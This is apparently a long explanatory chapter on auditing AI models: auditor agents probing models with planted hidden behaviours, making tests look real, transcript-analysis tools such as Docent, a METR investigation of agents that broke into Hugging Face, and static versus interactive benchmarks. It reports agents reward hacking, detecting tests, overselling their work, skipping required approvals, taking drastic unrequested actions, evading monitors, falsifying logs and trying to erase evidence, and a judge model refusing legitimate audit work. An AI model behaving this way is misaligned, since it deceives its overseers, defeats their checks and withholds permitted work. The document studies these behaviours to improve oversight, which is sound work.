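It is hard to know what an auditor agent has missed, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models with deliberately planted faults.

The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using one of two methods. This gave them 56 target models, one for each behaviour under each of the four combinations of training.

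An auditor agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each target and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if a judge model decided that any guess was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each target with each set of tools. The agent could always chat with the target normally, and the table shows the extra tools it had in some tests.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
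|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A batch of texts for the target to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| A batch of conversations in which the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A batch of prompts with the first words of the target's answer already supplied | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques, without the automatic batches | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
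| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used an assistant model to write many varied prompts and returned all the responses at once. The same techniques did not help when the agent had to think of each prompt itself. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent was able to make the target continue plain text, it never tried to.

The 58% figure also averages very different results. That tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on targets that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, which makes sense because continuing a text resembles how those targets were trained. On the hardest targets, which had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which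 of these targets is most like a future model with a hidden behaviour.

Access to the target's internal activity helped in some cases. With ordinary chat, the agent identified one target's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. A tool that picks out concepts active inside the model raised this to eight. But the agent succeeded in 15 runs when it supplied the first words of the target's answers in batches, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

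An auditor working in a public chat window couldn't use any of the extra techniques, because they all require control over the exact text the model receives or access to its internals.

### When an agent relies too much on another agent

In AuditBench, Petri's transcripts made the agent slightly worse overall because it relied on them too heavily. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to follow up ideas from Petri that the others almost never raised, such as whether the target wanted to preserve itself.

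The effect depended on the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Found with ordinary chat | Found with Petri's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 runs | 41 of 64 runs |
| Withholding information to protect animals | 60 of 64 runs | 37 of 64 runs |

In the animal welfare case, the agent often abandoned an easy way to find the answer. In another case, Petri's summaries correctly described a target that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook the growing enthusiasm for flattery and agreement.

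Sheshadri and colleagues used the first version of Petri with its standard seeds, many of which concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. Seeds written for these targets would probably have produced more useful transcripts. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available, might also have made better use of them.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the agent knew that the target had a hidden behaviour, while an auditor of a real model has to consider that there may be nothing to find. An audit could also count as successful and still leave a person with nine wrong guesses to rule out.

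### What the auditor agent reads first

In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) investigated how much an auditor agent's results depend on the background material it receives. They used Petri to test coding agents for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible task. Some auditor agents had no extra material, while others could look through a real codebase or read transcripts of the target attempting a benchmark of impossible coding tasks.

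The table shows the average score for reward hacking, from 1 to 10, across about 20 audits in each cell.

| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol auditing Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 auditing itself | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

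In the last row, Grok 4.5 looks either almost blameless or extremely prone to reward hacking, depending on what the auditor has read. Someone who saw only one of these audits could easily draw the wrong conclusion about the model.

Slater and colleagues tested whether the transcripts had helped by revealing the target's weaknesses. They removed the transcripts and left only the abstract of the paper about the benchmark, and most of the increase remained. The abstract may have given the auditor a better idea of how to set up an impossible task. When the researchers switched to different instructions for testing reward hacking, the transcripts no longer had a clear effect.

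The codebase lowered the scores in both pairs with Grok as the auditor. It may have limited the auditor to a scenario that gave the target little reason to cheat, or made the task more realistic, so that the target took it more seriously. The judges' realism scores rose in these two pairs, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5, but this is consistent with both explanations. The pairs with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor don't help settle the question, because their scores were already close to the minimum.

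Neither kind of material consistently affected the other two behaviours in the study, obeying harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wants a bad code change. Judge models produced all the scores, so human readers might have seen smaller differences. Slater and colleagues recommend piloting several auditor models before relying on the results of any one.

An AI may also refuse to do the audit. In the tests of harmful instructions, OpenAI's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 Sol as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the codebase. The researchers had planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge but replaced it because it refused so often.

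### Making a test look real

If a target recognises a test, it may behave better than it would with real users. This evaluation awareness is a particular concern with Petri because the auditor agent invents the whole setting, and a mistake in a made-up set of accounts could reveal that it is a test.

Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier research in which certain models said they suspected a test in 17–21% of audits. A target can recognise a test without mentioning it, so these figures are a lower limit on how often targets recognise one.

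To estimate an upper limit on how well the target can recognize an audit, the researchers showed a copy of it pairs of transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which it chose the audit. A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the audit about half the time. Because the model is asked to judge realism, it probably detects more signs of a test than it would during an ordinary conversation.

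Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to make audits more realistic through a process they call critique refinement. At each turn, the auditor agent writes four possible actions. A copy of the target criticises each action and the agent revises it, and they repeat this once. The copy then compares the revised actions in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the agent continues with the winner.

| Target | Realism win rate with ordinary Petri | With critique refinement |
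|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four targets improved, but each could still usually identify the audit. They also voiced suspicion less often, although GPT-5.5 had rarely done so before.

The researchers also ran coding targets inside real software such as Claude Code, a method they call DISH, so that the system prompt and tools would match those in actual use. On a set of coding tasks, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. The gains for the other three targets were not statistically significant. Combining DISH with a version of critique refinement gave the best result for every target on these tasks.

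Part of the remaining problem is that the tasks are unusual, since few programmers give a coding agent an opportunity to sabotage a competitor. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the opening messages from 50 real Claude Code sessions. Neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so the targets could still spot the simulation even when the task was ordinary.

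### What realistic tests find instead

Greater realism changes which failures an audit finds. In ordinary Petri audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour was drastic action nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. It tended to do this when it had been bluntly ordered to stand down and had no responsible person to contact. The realistic audits never created that situation. In them, GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels, and its average score for concerning behaviour fell.

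The score rose for the other three targets. Sonnet 4.6 had refused openly harmful requests, but it often went along with harm that was part of routine work or built up gradually, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. In long tasks, Opus 4.8 claimed to have taken actions it hadn't and skipped approvals that the system prompt required. An auditor who used only the blunt scenarios would have missed much of this.

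Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite Gram, a similar tool for testing Gemini agents. Its developers found almost no sabotage after they made the setting more realistic and removed hints to misbehave. The artificial tests may have caused the earlier sabotage, or the realistic tests may have contained too few opportunities for it, much as a codebase may have limited the auditor in the study by Slater and colleagues.

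Critique refinement also tends to draw the audit away from its original purpose. Another judge scored how closely each audit followed its seed, from 0 to 1, and the average for GPT-5.5 fell from 0.88 to 0.73. This was mainly due to feedback from GPT-5.5's copy, which took the audit's goal into account in only about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A fraud audit that turns into a realistic conversation about office software is useless, so the person reading the transcript has to check that it still tests what it was meant to test.

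The method also has a copy of the target criticise the test and choose what happens next, so the copy could, in principle, steer the audit away from the target's weaknesses. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this, but they didn't test for it. They expect people could detect such collusion in current models. Using a different model as the critic would reduce the risk, though that model might be worse at predicting what the target will find suspicious.

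Critique refinement is also expensive, costing about as much as the 235-turn audits described earlier, whose most concerning branches scored higher but were less realistic. The longer audits are better for finding as many failures as possible, while the more realistic refined audits are better for judging whether a failure would occur in real use, especially if the target behaves differently when it recognises a test.

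### The rules that nobody broke

An auditor agent can hold hundreds of conversations with a target and still leave parts of it untested. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to play the customer of a flight-booking assistant. The assistant had to follow 20 rules, such as refusing to book restricted destinations and asking for confirmation before changing a booking. The auditor saw only the assistant's replies, while automatic checks searched the full record, including tool calls, for violations.

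The training encouraged variety by rewarding the auditor less for finding the same violation again. For example, a violation with a severity of 4 earned 4 points the first time in a conversation, 2 the second time and nothing after that. The auditor also earned credit for reaching new stages of a booking and for finding violations that were rare in earlier conversations. It lost points for writing messages that a real customer wouldn't send.

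The researchers tested each auditor in 50 conversations and counted how many of the 20 rules the assistant broke at least once.

| Auditor | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| Random customer scenarios with no trained auditor | 1 |
| A larger model with no special training | 7 |
| The best trained auditor | 12 |

The trained auditor clearly found a wider range of violations. It also found about 11 per conversation, though three rules accounted for 79% of them. These appear to be the rules about mentioning premium fares, suggesting a return trip and asking for confirmation. An assistant can break the first two repeatedly without doing much harm.

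The results for the other eight rules are harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues designed the system so that some sequence of customer requests could make each rule apply, but the assistant may still obey a rule when it applies. The assistant may have obeyed all eight, or the auditor may never have tested some of them. Suppose one of the eight is the ban on restricted destinations. The table shows what three different audits could establish about that rule.

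| Conversations in which the customer asks for a restricted destination | Violations | 95% Wilson interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0% to 7% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% to 66% |
| 0 | 0 | No evidence |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of rules broken "policy coverage". On that measure, all three audits would get the same result for this rule, and an auditor that thoroughly tested every rule on a perfectly obedient assistant would score 0%.

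As with the grid of medicines, the remedy is to count tests as well as failures. The automatic checks could record each request for a restricted destination, whether or not the assistant agreed. A person could then see which of the eight rules the assistant had obeyed and write new scenarios for the rules the auditor had never tested.

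## How are long transcripts investigated after something has gone wrong?

After an incident or a large test, an investigator has to work out what happened and why from existing transcripts, which may have gaps. An auditor probing a chatbot can ask it another question, but an investigator may not be able to, because the system may have changed or gone offline.

There is also too much for a person to read. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many turns to complete a task, and Transluce points out that a single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words). Reading 200,000 tokens of English at a normal speed would take about ten hours, and a test with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each produces 1,000 transcripts.

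A keyword search helps only if the investigator knows the right words. An agent that needs a missing program might get an error message, give up without saying why, or try to write its own version of the program. To find all of these cases, the investigator has to search by meaning.

### Searching and grouping

Transluce built Docent for this kind of work. The user loads the transcripts, along with the correct solutions if there are any, and types a description of what to look for, such as cases where the agent needed the internet but couldn't connect. A language model reads the transcripts and returns the matching passages, however they are worded (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Introducing Docent*).

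A search can return hundreds of matches, so Docent also groups them. It writes a short description of how each transcript matches the search. A large model proposes categories from these descriptions, and a smaller one assigns each match to a category. Docent then adjusts the categories to minimize overlap and cover as many matches as possible.

The description can be vague. Meng and colleagues asked whether the agent ever did anything completely irrelevant to its task, and Docent returned ten cases in which GPT-4o got stuck and started writing gibberish, including a mention of "chestnut facts", a phrase nobody would have thought to search for.

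### The missing packages in InterCode

InterCode is a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-4o attempted 79 of them five times each and solved 68.6%. Meng and colleagues asked Docent to group the reasons GPT-4o got stuck. Many involved software that wasn't installed, so they ran a second grouping to see what kinds of software the agent had tried to use. They then installed 14 packages, turned on internet access and reran the test. The solve rate rose to 78%, or about 37 more successes if the number of attempts was the same.

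Meng and colleagues attribute the gain to the packages, but they had added internet access at the same time. At least one task required the agent to download a file, so internet access must have contributed something. The result is good evidence that the test environment was limiting GPT-4o's performance. They would also have needed a run with only the packages and one with only internet access to separate the two causes.

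GPT-4o still failed 11 tasks on all five attempts. The researchers checked these by hand and found that four were broken. In one of the four, the agent had found the right flag but the answer key was wrong. For the other seven, they used Docent to edit the transcript at a chosen point and let the agent continue from there.

| What went wrong | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
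| The agent misread the format of some numbers | Encouraged it to consider other formats | Solved |
| It didn't rearrange an equation | Asked it to rewrite the formula | Solved |
| It found a suspicious file but didn't investigate | Suggested a tool and hinted at where data might be hidden | Solved |
| It ignored a file named "hidden" | Pointed it to the file | Solved |
| Its code relied on variables that no longer existed | Corrected the code in three places | Solved |
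| It couldn't work out what a long script did | Tried to get round problems with the test software | Not solved |
| It didn't apply the method needed to break a cipher | Hinted at the method several times | Not solved |

Meng and colleagues call the successful changes minor, but some gave the agent much more help than others. An agent told to consider other formats still has to work out which one is right. For the suspicious file, the researchers had looked up where the flag was before giving the hint.

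Some of the successes could also be luck. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so the researchers would have needed repeated runs with and without each hint to rule out luck.

### The exposed answer in Cybench

Cybench is a harder set of hacking tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made five attempts at each of 40 tasks and solved 25%. Meng and colleagues searched the transcripts for tasks it had solved through unintended shortcuts. They found one in which the flag also appeared in a setup file. Claude had read it there instead of attacking the practice website as intended.

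The researchers removed the flag from the file contents in the transcript and had Claude continue from there ten times. It failed every time. This is a cleaner test than the one on InterCode because only one thing changed. Ten failures give a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 28% for its success rate, so Claude might still have solved the task occasionally without the leak. Even if it had used the shortcut on all five of its original attempts, that would account for only 2.5 percentage points of its 25% score.

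The same method can test why a model refused a request. AgentHarm is a benchmark that measures whether agents will help with harmful tasks. In one run, an agent running on Claude tried to open a file that didn't exist, and the error message included a file path containing "harmful_tools". The agent then refused to help plagiarise a short story. When the researchers changed "harmful_tools" to "tools", it agreed to help. The original refusal would have made Claude look safer, even though the path had revealed that the request was part of a test. This is only one request, so it is little evidence of how often such clues affect the results.

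Docent makes these re-runs possible by saving snapshots of the agent's virtual machine, the simulated computer it works on. An investigator who has only the text of a transcript can edit the conversation but has to reconstruct the files and programs as they were at the point where the re-run starts.

### Turning a vague complaint into a rubric

A search for "cheating" returns whatever matches the language model's interpretation of the word. People also find such terms hard to define consistently, and *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk on Transluce's work, gives sycophancy as an example. The investigator therefore needs a rubric, a set of written instructions for the judge model, before counting anything.

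According to Transluce's *Precisely understand complex AI behaviors*, Docent reads through the transcripts, drafts a rubric, asks the user about ambiguous points and suggests changes. The user then checks individual matches, each with an explanation. The user's criterion can change at this stage, as it did for users of EvalGen.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied two detailed rubrics to about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. One covered overselling, in which an agent makes false or overconfident claims about its work, and the other covered monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission.

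Under the overselling rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the judge first collects every claim about what the agent did or checked, such as "All builds and tests pass", leaving out plans and admissions of doubt. It then looks in the transcript for evidence about each claim. This procedure is easier to apply consistently than a question about whether the agent exaggerated. A person who disagrees with a verdict can also see which claim or piece of evidence the judge got wrong.

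The table shows how often the judges found a severe case.

| Behaviour | SWE-chat, a public dataset | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of the honest SWE-chat sessions for overselling, more than half of its flags would be false alarms. The results from Transluce's own sessions are somewhat reassuring, because the judge flagged only about four of them and so raised at most about four false alarms. But it may be less accurate on the public SWE-chat sessions, which come from different users.

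The judge can also miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, used a tool to search transcripts from past tests for cheating, and had people check every case of successful cheating it reported. NIST still warns that the tool may have missed some.

### Analysis plans

An investigator can also ask a coding agent, such as Claude Code, to do the whole analysis. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such an agent may misread the data, make unjustified assumptions or choose examples that support a misleading story. These mistakes don't show in the finished report, and searching hundreds of lines of the agent's logs for them is tedious.

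The coding agent writes an analysis plan, a short program that Docent displays as a series of steps. A query step selects, groups or counts records by exact rules. A reading step gives the selected records to a language model with a fixed prompt, and the model returns a summary or judgement that cites the passages it used. A person can trace each result back to the query or prompt that produced it.

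Transluce demonstrated this on SWE-rebench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can solve real software problems. Claude Code wrote a plan with two steps:

1. Select 200 successful runs.
2. Have GPT-5.5 read each run and judge it for cheating against a rubric.

A reviewer can see from the first step that the analysis leaves out failed runs. It can estimate how many of the successes involved cheating, but it will miss runs in which the agent tried to cheat and failed. That makes sense for checking the benchmark's scores, but not for judging how honest the agent is. In a written report, this choice might appear only in passing or not at all.

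Reading steps can require a person's approval before they run, although users can turn on automatic approval, according to Transluce's documentation. If the user adds a step or changes a prompt, Docent reuses the saved results of any steps the change doesn't affect.

A plan shows exactly what the language model had to do, but the model can still do it badly. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of the same documentation, warns that a model asked to compare two transcripts is likely to report a difference even if there isn't one. Direct comparisons are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them. The guide recommends measuring each transcript separately, for example by how long the agent explored the files before starting work, and then charting the results.

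Like a log, a plan also can't show what the investigator left out, such as nine other rubrics that gave less dramatic results.

### What pass rates had hidden

Investigators can use the same methods when nothing has obviously gone wrong but a score may be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* (2025) examined 6,390 transcripts from agents based on nine models, covering 71 hacking tasks with ten attempts per task for each model. The researchers looked at the length and make-up of the agents' messages and the kinds of comments the agents made to find out whether the pass rates reflected what the models could really do.

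| What the agents did | How often |
|---|---|
| Refused to do the task | 10% of one agent's attempts |
| Triggered the model provider's policy filter | 30% of another agent's attempts |
| Said that the task was impossible, or something similar | About 30% of several agents' messages on difficult tasks |
| Used a tool on a turn, as instructed | Less than half of the turns for two agents |

A pass rate treats all of these as ordinary failures. Suppose two agents each solve half of the tasks they are allowed to attempt, but a filter blocks one of them 30% of the time. Their pass rates will be 50% and 35%, and the second agent will look less capable than it is. Anyone who bypassed the filter would get a more capable hacker than you would expect from the score. The institute can't correct the score just by excluding the blocked attempts, because the filter may block some kinds of task more than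 others.

The figure for giving up needs care too, because it counts messages rather than attempts. An agent can send many messages in a single attempt saying that the task is impossible.

The results also suggest different remedies. The AI Security Institute says that frequent refusals could justify further attempts to draw out the model's capabilities, while trouble with tools might call for changes to the test environment. Evaluators can act on such findings without statistical analysis.

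Time limits can have a similar effect. A summary of Transluce's work in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the earlier GPT-5 Codex on the Terminal-Bench benchmark. Using Docent, Transluce found that the newer model ran out of time on 49% of runs and the older one on 29%. If about a third of the extra timed-out runs would otherwise have succeeded, they would explain the whole gap. That is plausible, but running both models again with a longer limit would test it directly.

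### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another but had been communicating through an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

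METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attempt to find out why. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had two main sources:

- A copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the researchers identified about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files.
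- About 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem.

For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Researchers can use this kind of sample to study what the attackers did, but not to learn how many agents stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board, whether or not the agent had attacked anything. Some were also in the earlier set.

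METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board before the attack quickly joined in. This figure covers only agents on the board, out of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had started.

To check how complete the transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. The sample is small for that claim, since even 100 matches would give a 95% Wilson interval that starts at 96%. Many of the transcripts had gaps, so METR estimates that they contained slightly over 90% of the activity.

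### When AI does the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the researchers delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and picked out passages for the researchers to read. METR says without AI, an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available, but it also describes several mistakes.

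One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, the mistake Transluce's guide warns about.

A subtler problem was that the analysis agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

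The second opinion came from another AI reader and made the account worse. The researchers could correct the account only because they had looked into the case themselves, and they admit that they couldn't look into every anecdote in the report.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation, since about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were running on it. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident that it would have detected any.

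### What METR concluded about motive

METR concluded that the agents' attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the software that marks their work, rather than by the obvious goal of stealing the answers to their tasks.

Several pieces of evidence support this. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the required way, and agents with such tasks had started looking for ways to cheat. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but according to their reasoning and messages, they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the required way. A stolen answer would therefore have been of little use, while information about the scorer could have helped them all. The attack also grew out of larger projects on the message board that aimed to fool the scorer.

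The agents were wrong about the scorer. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they got their answers. Without the agents' written reasoning, an investigator who knew how the test worked would have struggled to make sense of their behaviour.

METR words its answers cautiously and calls them preliminary. The attack also involved many agents, and a summary of its purpose doesn't necessarily explain why each one took part. One agent that coordinated much of the earlier work also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs it had to attack. Many others joined because they expected the work to be useful to the group, and they showed a general inclination to help their peers.

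### Missing records and stated reasons

The gaps in the transcripts matter more because they may not be random. Some came from resets that wiped an agent's recent activity, and METR found that some agents had tried to trigger such resets to hide evidence. It saw no sign that they had succeeded, though a successful attempt might not have left one. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had also gained enough access to its systems to alter the entries fairly easily. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, because they had little reason to.

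Some of the surviving records were false. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one that ran. A tamper-evident log would only have preserved these false entries. All the cases METR found were small, obvious experiments. More skilful fakes would be harder to find, and METR's automated search missed at least one case the researchers already knew about.

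The agents' reasoning raises a different problem, because a model can write down a reason that didn't cause its behaviour. Some evidence suggests that these agents weren't writing for an audience, since they openly discussed faking their records and, as METR notes, seemed to assume the scorer wouldn't read their reasoning. But even a candid explanation can leave out the cause. In the AgentHarm example, Claude might have explained its refusal by saying that plagiarism is wrong, which would have sounded complete, yet it agreed to help once the researchers had changed the file path.

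A similar test might have settled the question of motive. The researchers could have told some agents truthfully that nothing would check how they got their answers, and seen whether they still joined the attack. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal model that METR couldn't use. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

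The investigation did not cover how the agents came to behave this way. One researcher pointed out that they had been trained to work with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed requests from the message board. Before the investigation began, METR had called for outside researchers to examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

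## What do interactive audits find that static benchmarks miss, and what do they give up?

Suppose the pharmacy tests its chatbot on a benchmark of 500 questions about medicines and gets no dangerous answers. An outside auditor then writes 40 probes and gets five dangerous answers. Both results can be right, because the auditor followed up whatever looked promising instead of asking a fixed set of questions.

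If the 500 questions are a random sample from a larger set, the clean result limits how often the chatbot can fail on that set. A chatbot with a failure rate of *p* answers all 500 safely with a probability of (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 0.6% that probability is only about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. Dividing 3 by the number of questions gives nearly the same limit. (The Wilson interval, which allows for error in both directions, gives 0.8%.)

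The limit applies only to questions like those in the benchmark. If all 500 are single questions in clear English, the pharmacy hasn't learned how the model responds when a customer mentions a doctor's approval halfway through a long conversation.

The auditor's five failures prove that the chatbot can give dangerous advice. They don't show that it does so 12.5% of the time, because the auditor chose probes that seemed likely to fail. The rate for customers also depends on how often they ask such things:

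overall failure rate = share of questions of this kind × failure rate on them

Suppose fresh samples confirm a failure rate of 12.5% on questions that mention both warfarin and a doctor's approval, and the chatbot never fails on anything else. If one customer question in 1,000 is of this kind, the overall rate is 0.0125%. A million questions would produce about 125 dangerous answers, yet a random sample of 500 would have only a 6% chance of catching one. If one question in ten were of this kind, the overall rate would be 1.25%, and a random sample of 500 with no failures would be very unlikely. The auditor can't tell which case applies without knowing what customers ask.

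### What each method gives up

| | Static benchmark | Interactive audit |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Finds only the failures that its items trigger | Can follow a surprise to failures nobody expected |
| Comparability between models | Good, if every model gets the same items and settings | Poor, because each model's answers lead to different probes |
| Frequency | Estimates a rate for inputs like its items | Proves that a failure exists, but needs fresh samples to estimate a rate |
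| Cost | Expensive to build, cheap to run again | Needs new work for each model |
| Contamination | Serious once the items are public | Low for new probes, until somebody publishes them |
| Repeatability | Anyone with the items and the same software can rerun it | Others can resend the probes but can't repeat the search exactly |

Comparing models is the hardest of these for an audit. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that attack success rates often don't support conclusions about which system is safer or which attack works better, because many of the comparisons are between unlike things or use measurements of doubtful validity.

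The number of attempts alone can greatly change the reported success rate. If each attempt with a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, a team that tries every prompt once will report a success rate of about 5%, while a team that tries each prompt ten times and counts it as a success if any attempt works will report about 40% for the same model.

Testing two models on the same prompts isn't a fair comparison if the auditor found those prompts by attacking only one of them. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 10% of a large pool of questions, but their failures are unrelated. An auditor searches for 20 questions that the first chatbot gets wrong, then tries them on the second, which fails on about two. The second looks ten times safer, although the two are equally safe. Reusing saved tests on another model, as Ribeiro and Lundberg did with Google's classifier, is therefore a poor way to rank models,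 though it is a good way to find failures. For a fair ranking, the auditor has to choose the questions before seeing either chatbot's answers, or search for failures in both with equal effort and under the same rules.

Long conversations are also difficult to repeat. Someone can resend the auditor's messages in order, but a later one may respond to something the target didn't write this time. A second auditor could instead start from the same hypothesis and adapt to the new answers. That would test whether the failure is easy to reproduce, but it wouldn't repeat the original test.

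### A medical trial with 1,298 people

A benchmark can also miss failures that arise only when people use the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) reported an Oxford-led randomised trial in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

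The researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the answers included at least one relevant condition.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
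| The model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because participants left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The second drop happened because participants didn't pick out the right suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third were correct.

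The control group, who had no chatbot, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the participants with chatbots. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in choosing what to do. Without a control group, the researchers would have known that people struggled with the chatbots, but not that a search engine served them at least as well.

The transcripts also contained a failure that averages would hide. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

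To see whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. In several cases, models scored above 80% on a topic where participants using them succeeded less than 20% of the time.

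They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and had difficulty with different scenarios. An auditor agent that plays a customer may have the same weakness, since it can describe its problem more clearly than many customers would.

Scoring may partly explain the gap between the models' average of 94.9% and the participants' score of under 34.5%. An answer counted as correct if it contained any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The scenarios were also invented, so participants weren't ill or frightened. The models date from 2024, and current ones may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they are.

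Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, found a similar problem outside medicine. They had people answer 396 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, by talking to one of two models. Across 7,336 conversations, a model's accuracy alone did not predict how accurate people would be with its help. Training a simulated user on some of these conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of real users on new questions by more than 20 points. Simulated users may therefore work better when researchers train them on real conversations instead of just telling them to act like a patient.

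### Twenty benchmarks and one ranking

Static and interactive tests can also rank different models first. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) compares a user ranking of six systems that accept speech and reply in text with the systems' results on 20 existing datasets. The ranking comes from roughly 7,500 votes by 484 people. For each vote, a participant asked aloud whatever they would expect to ask a voice assistant, saw replies from two unnamed systems and chose the better one.

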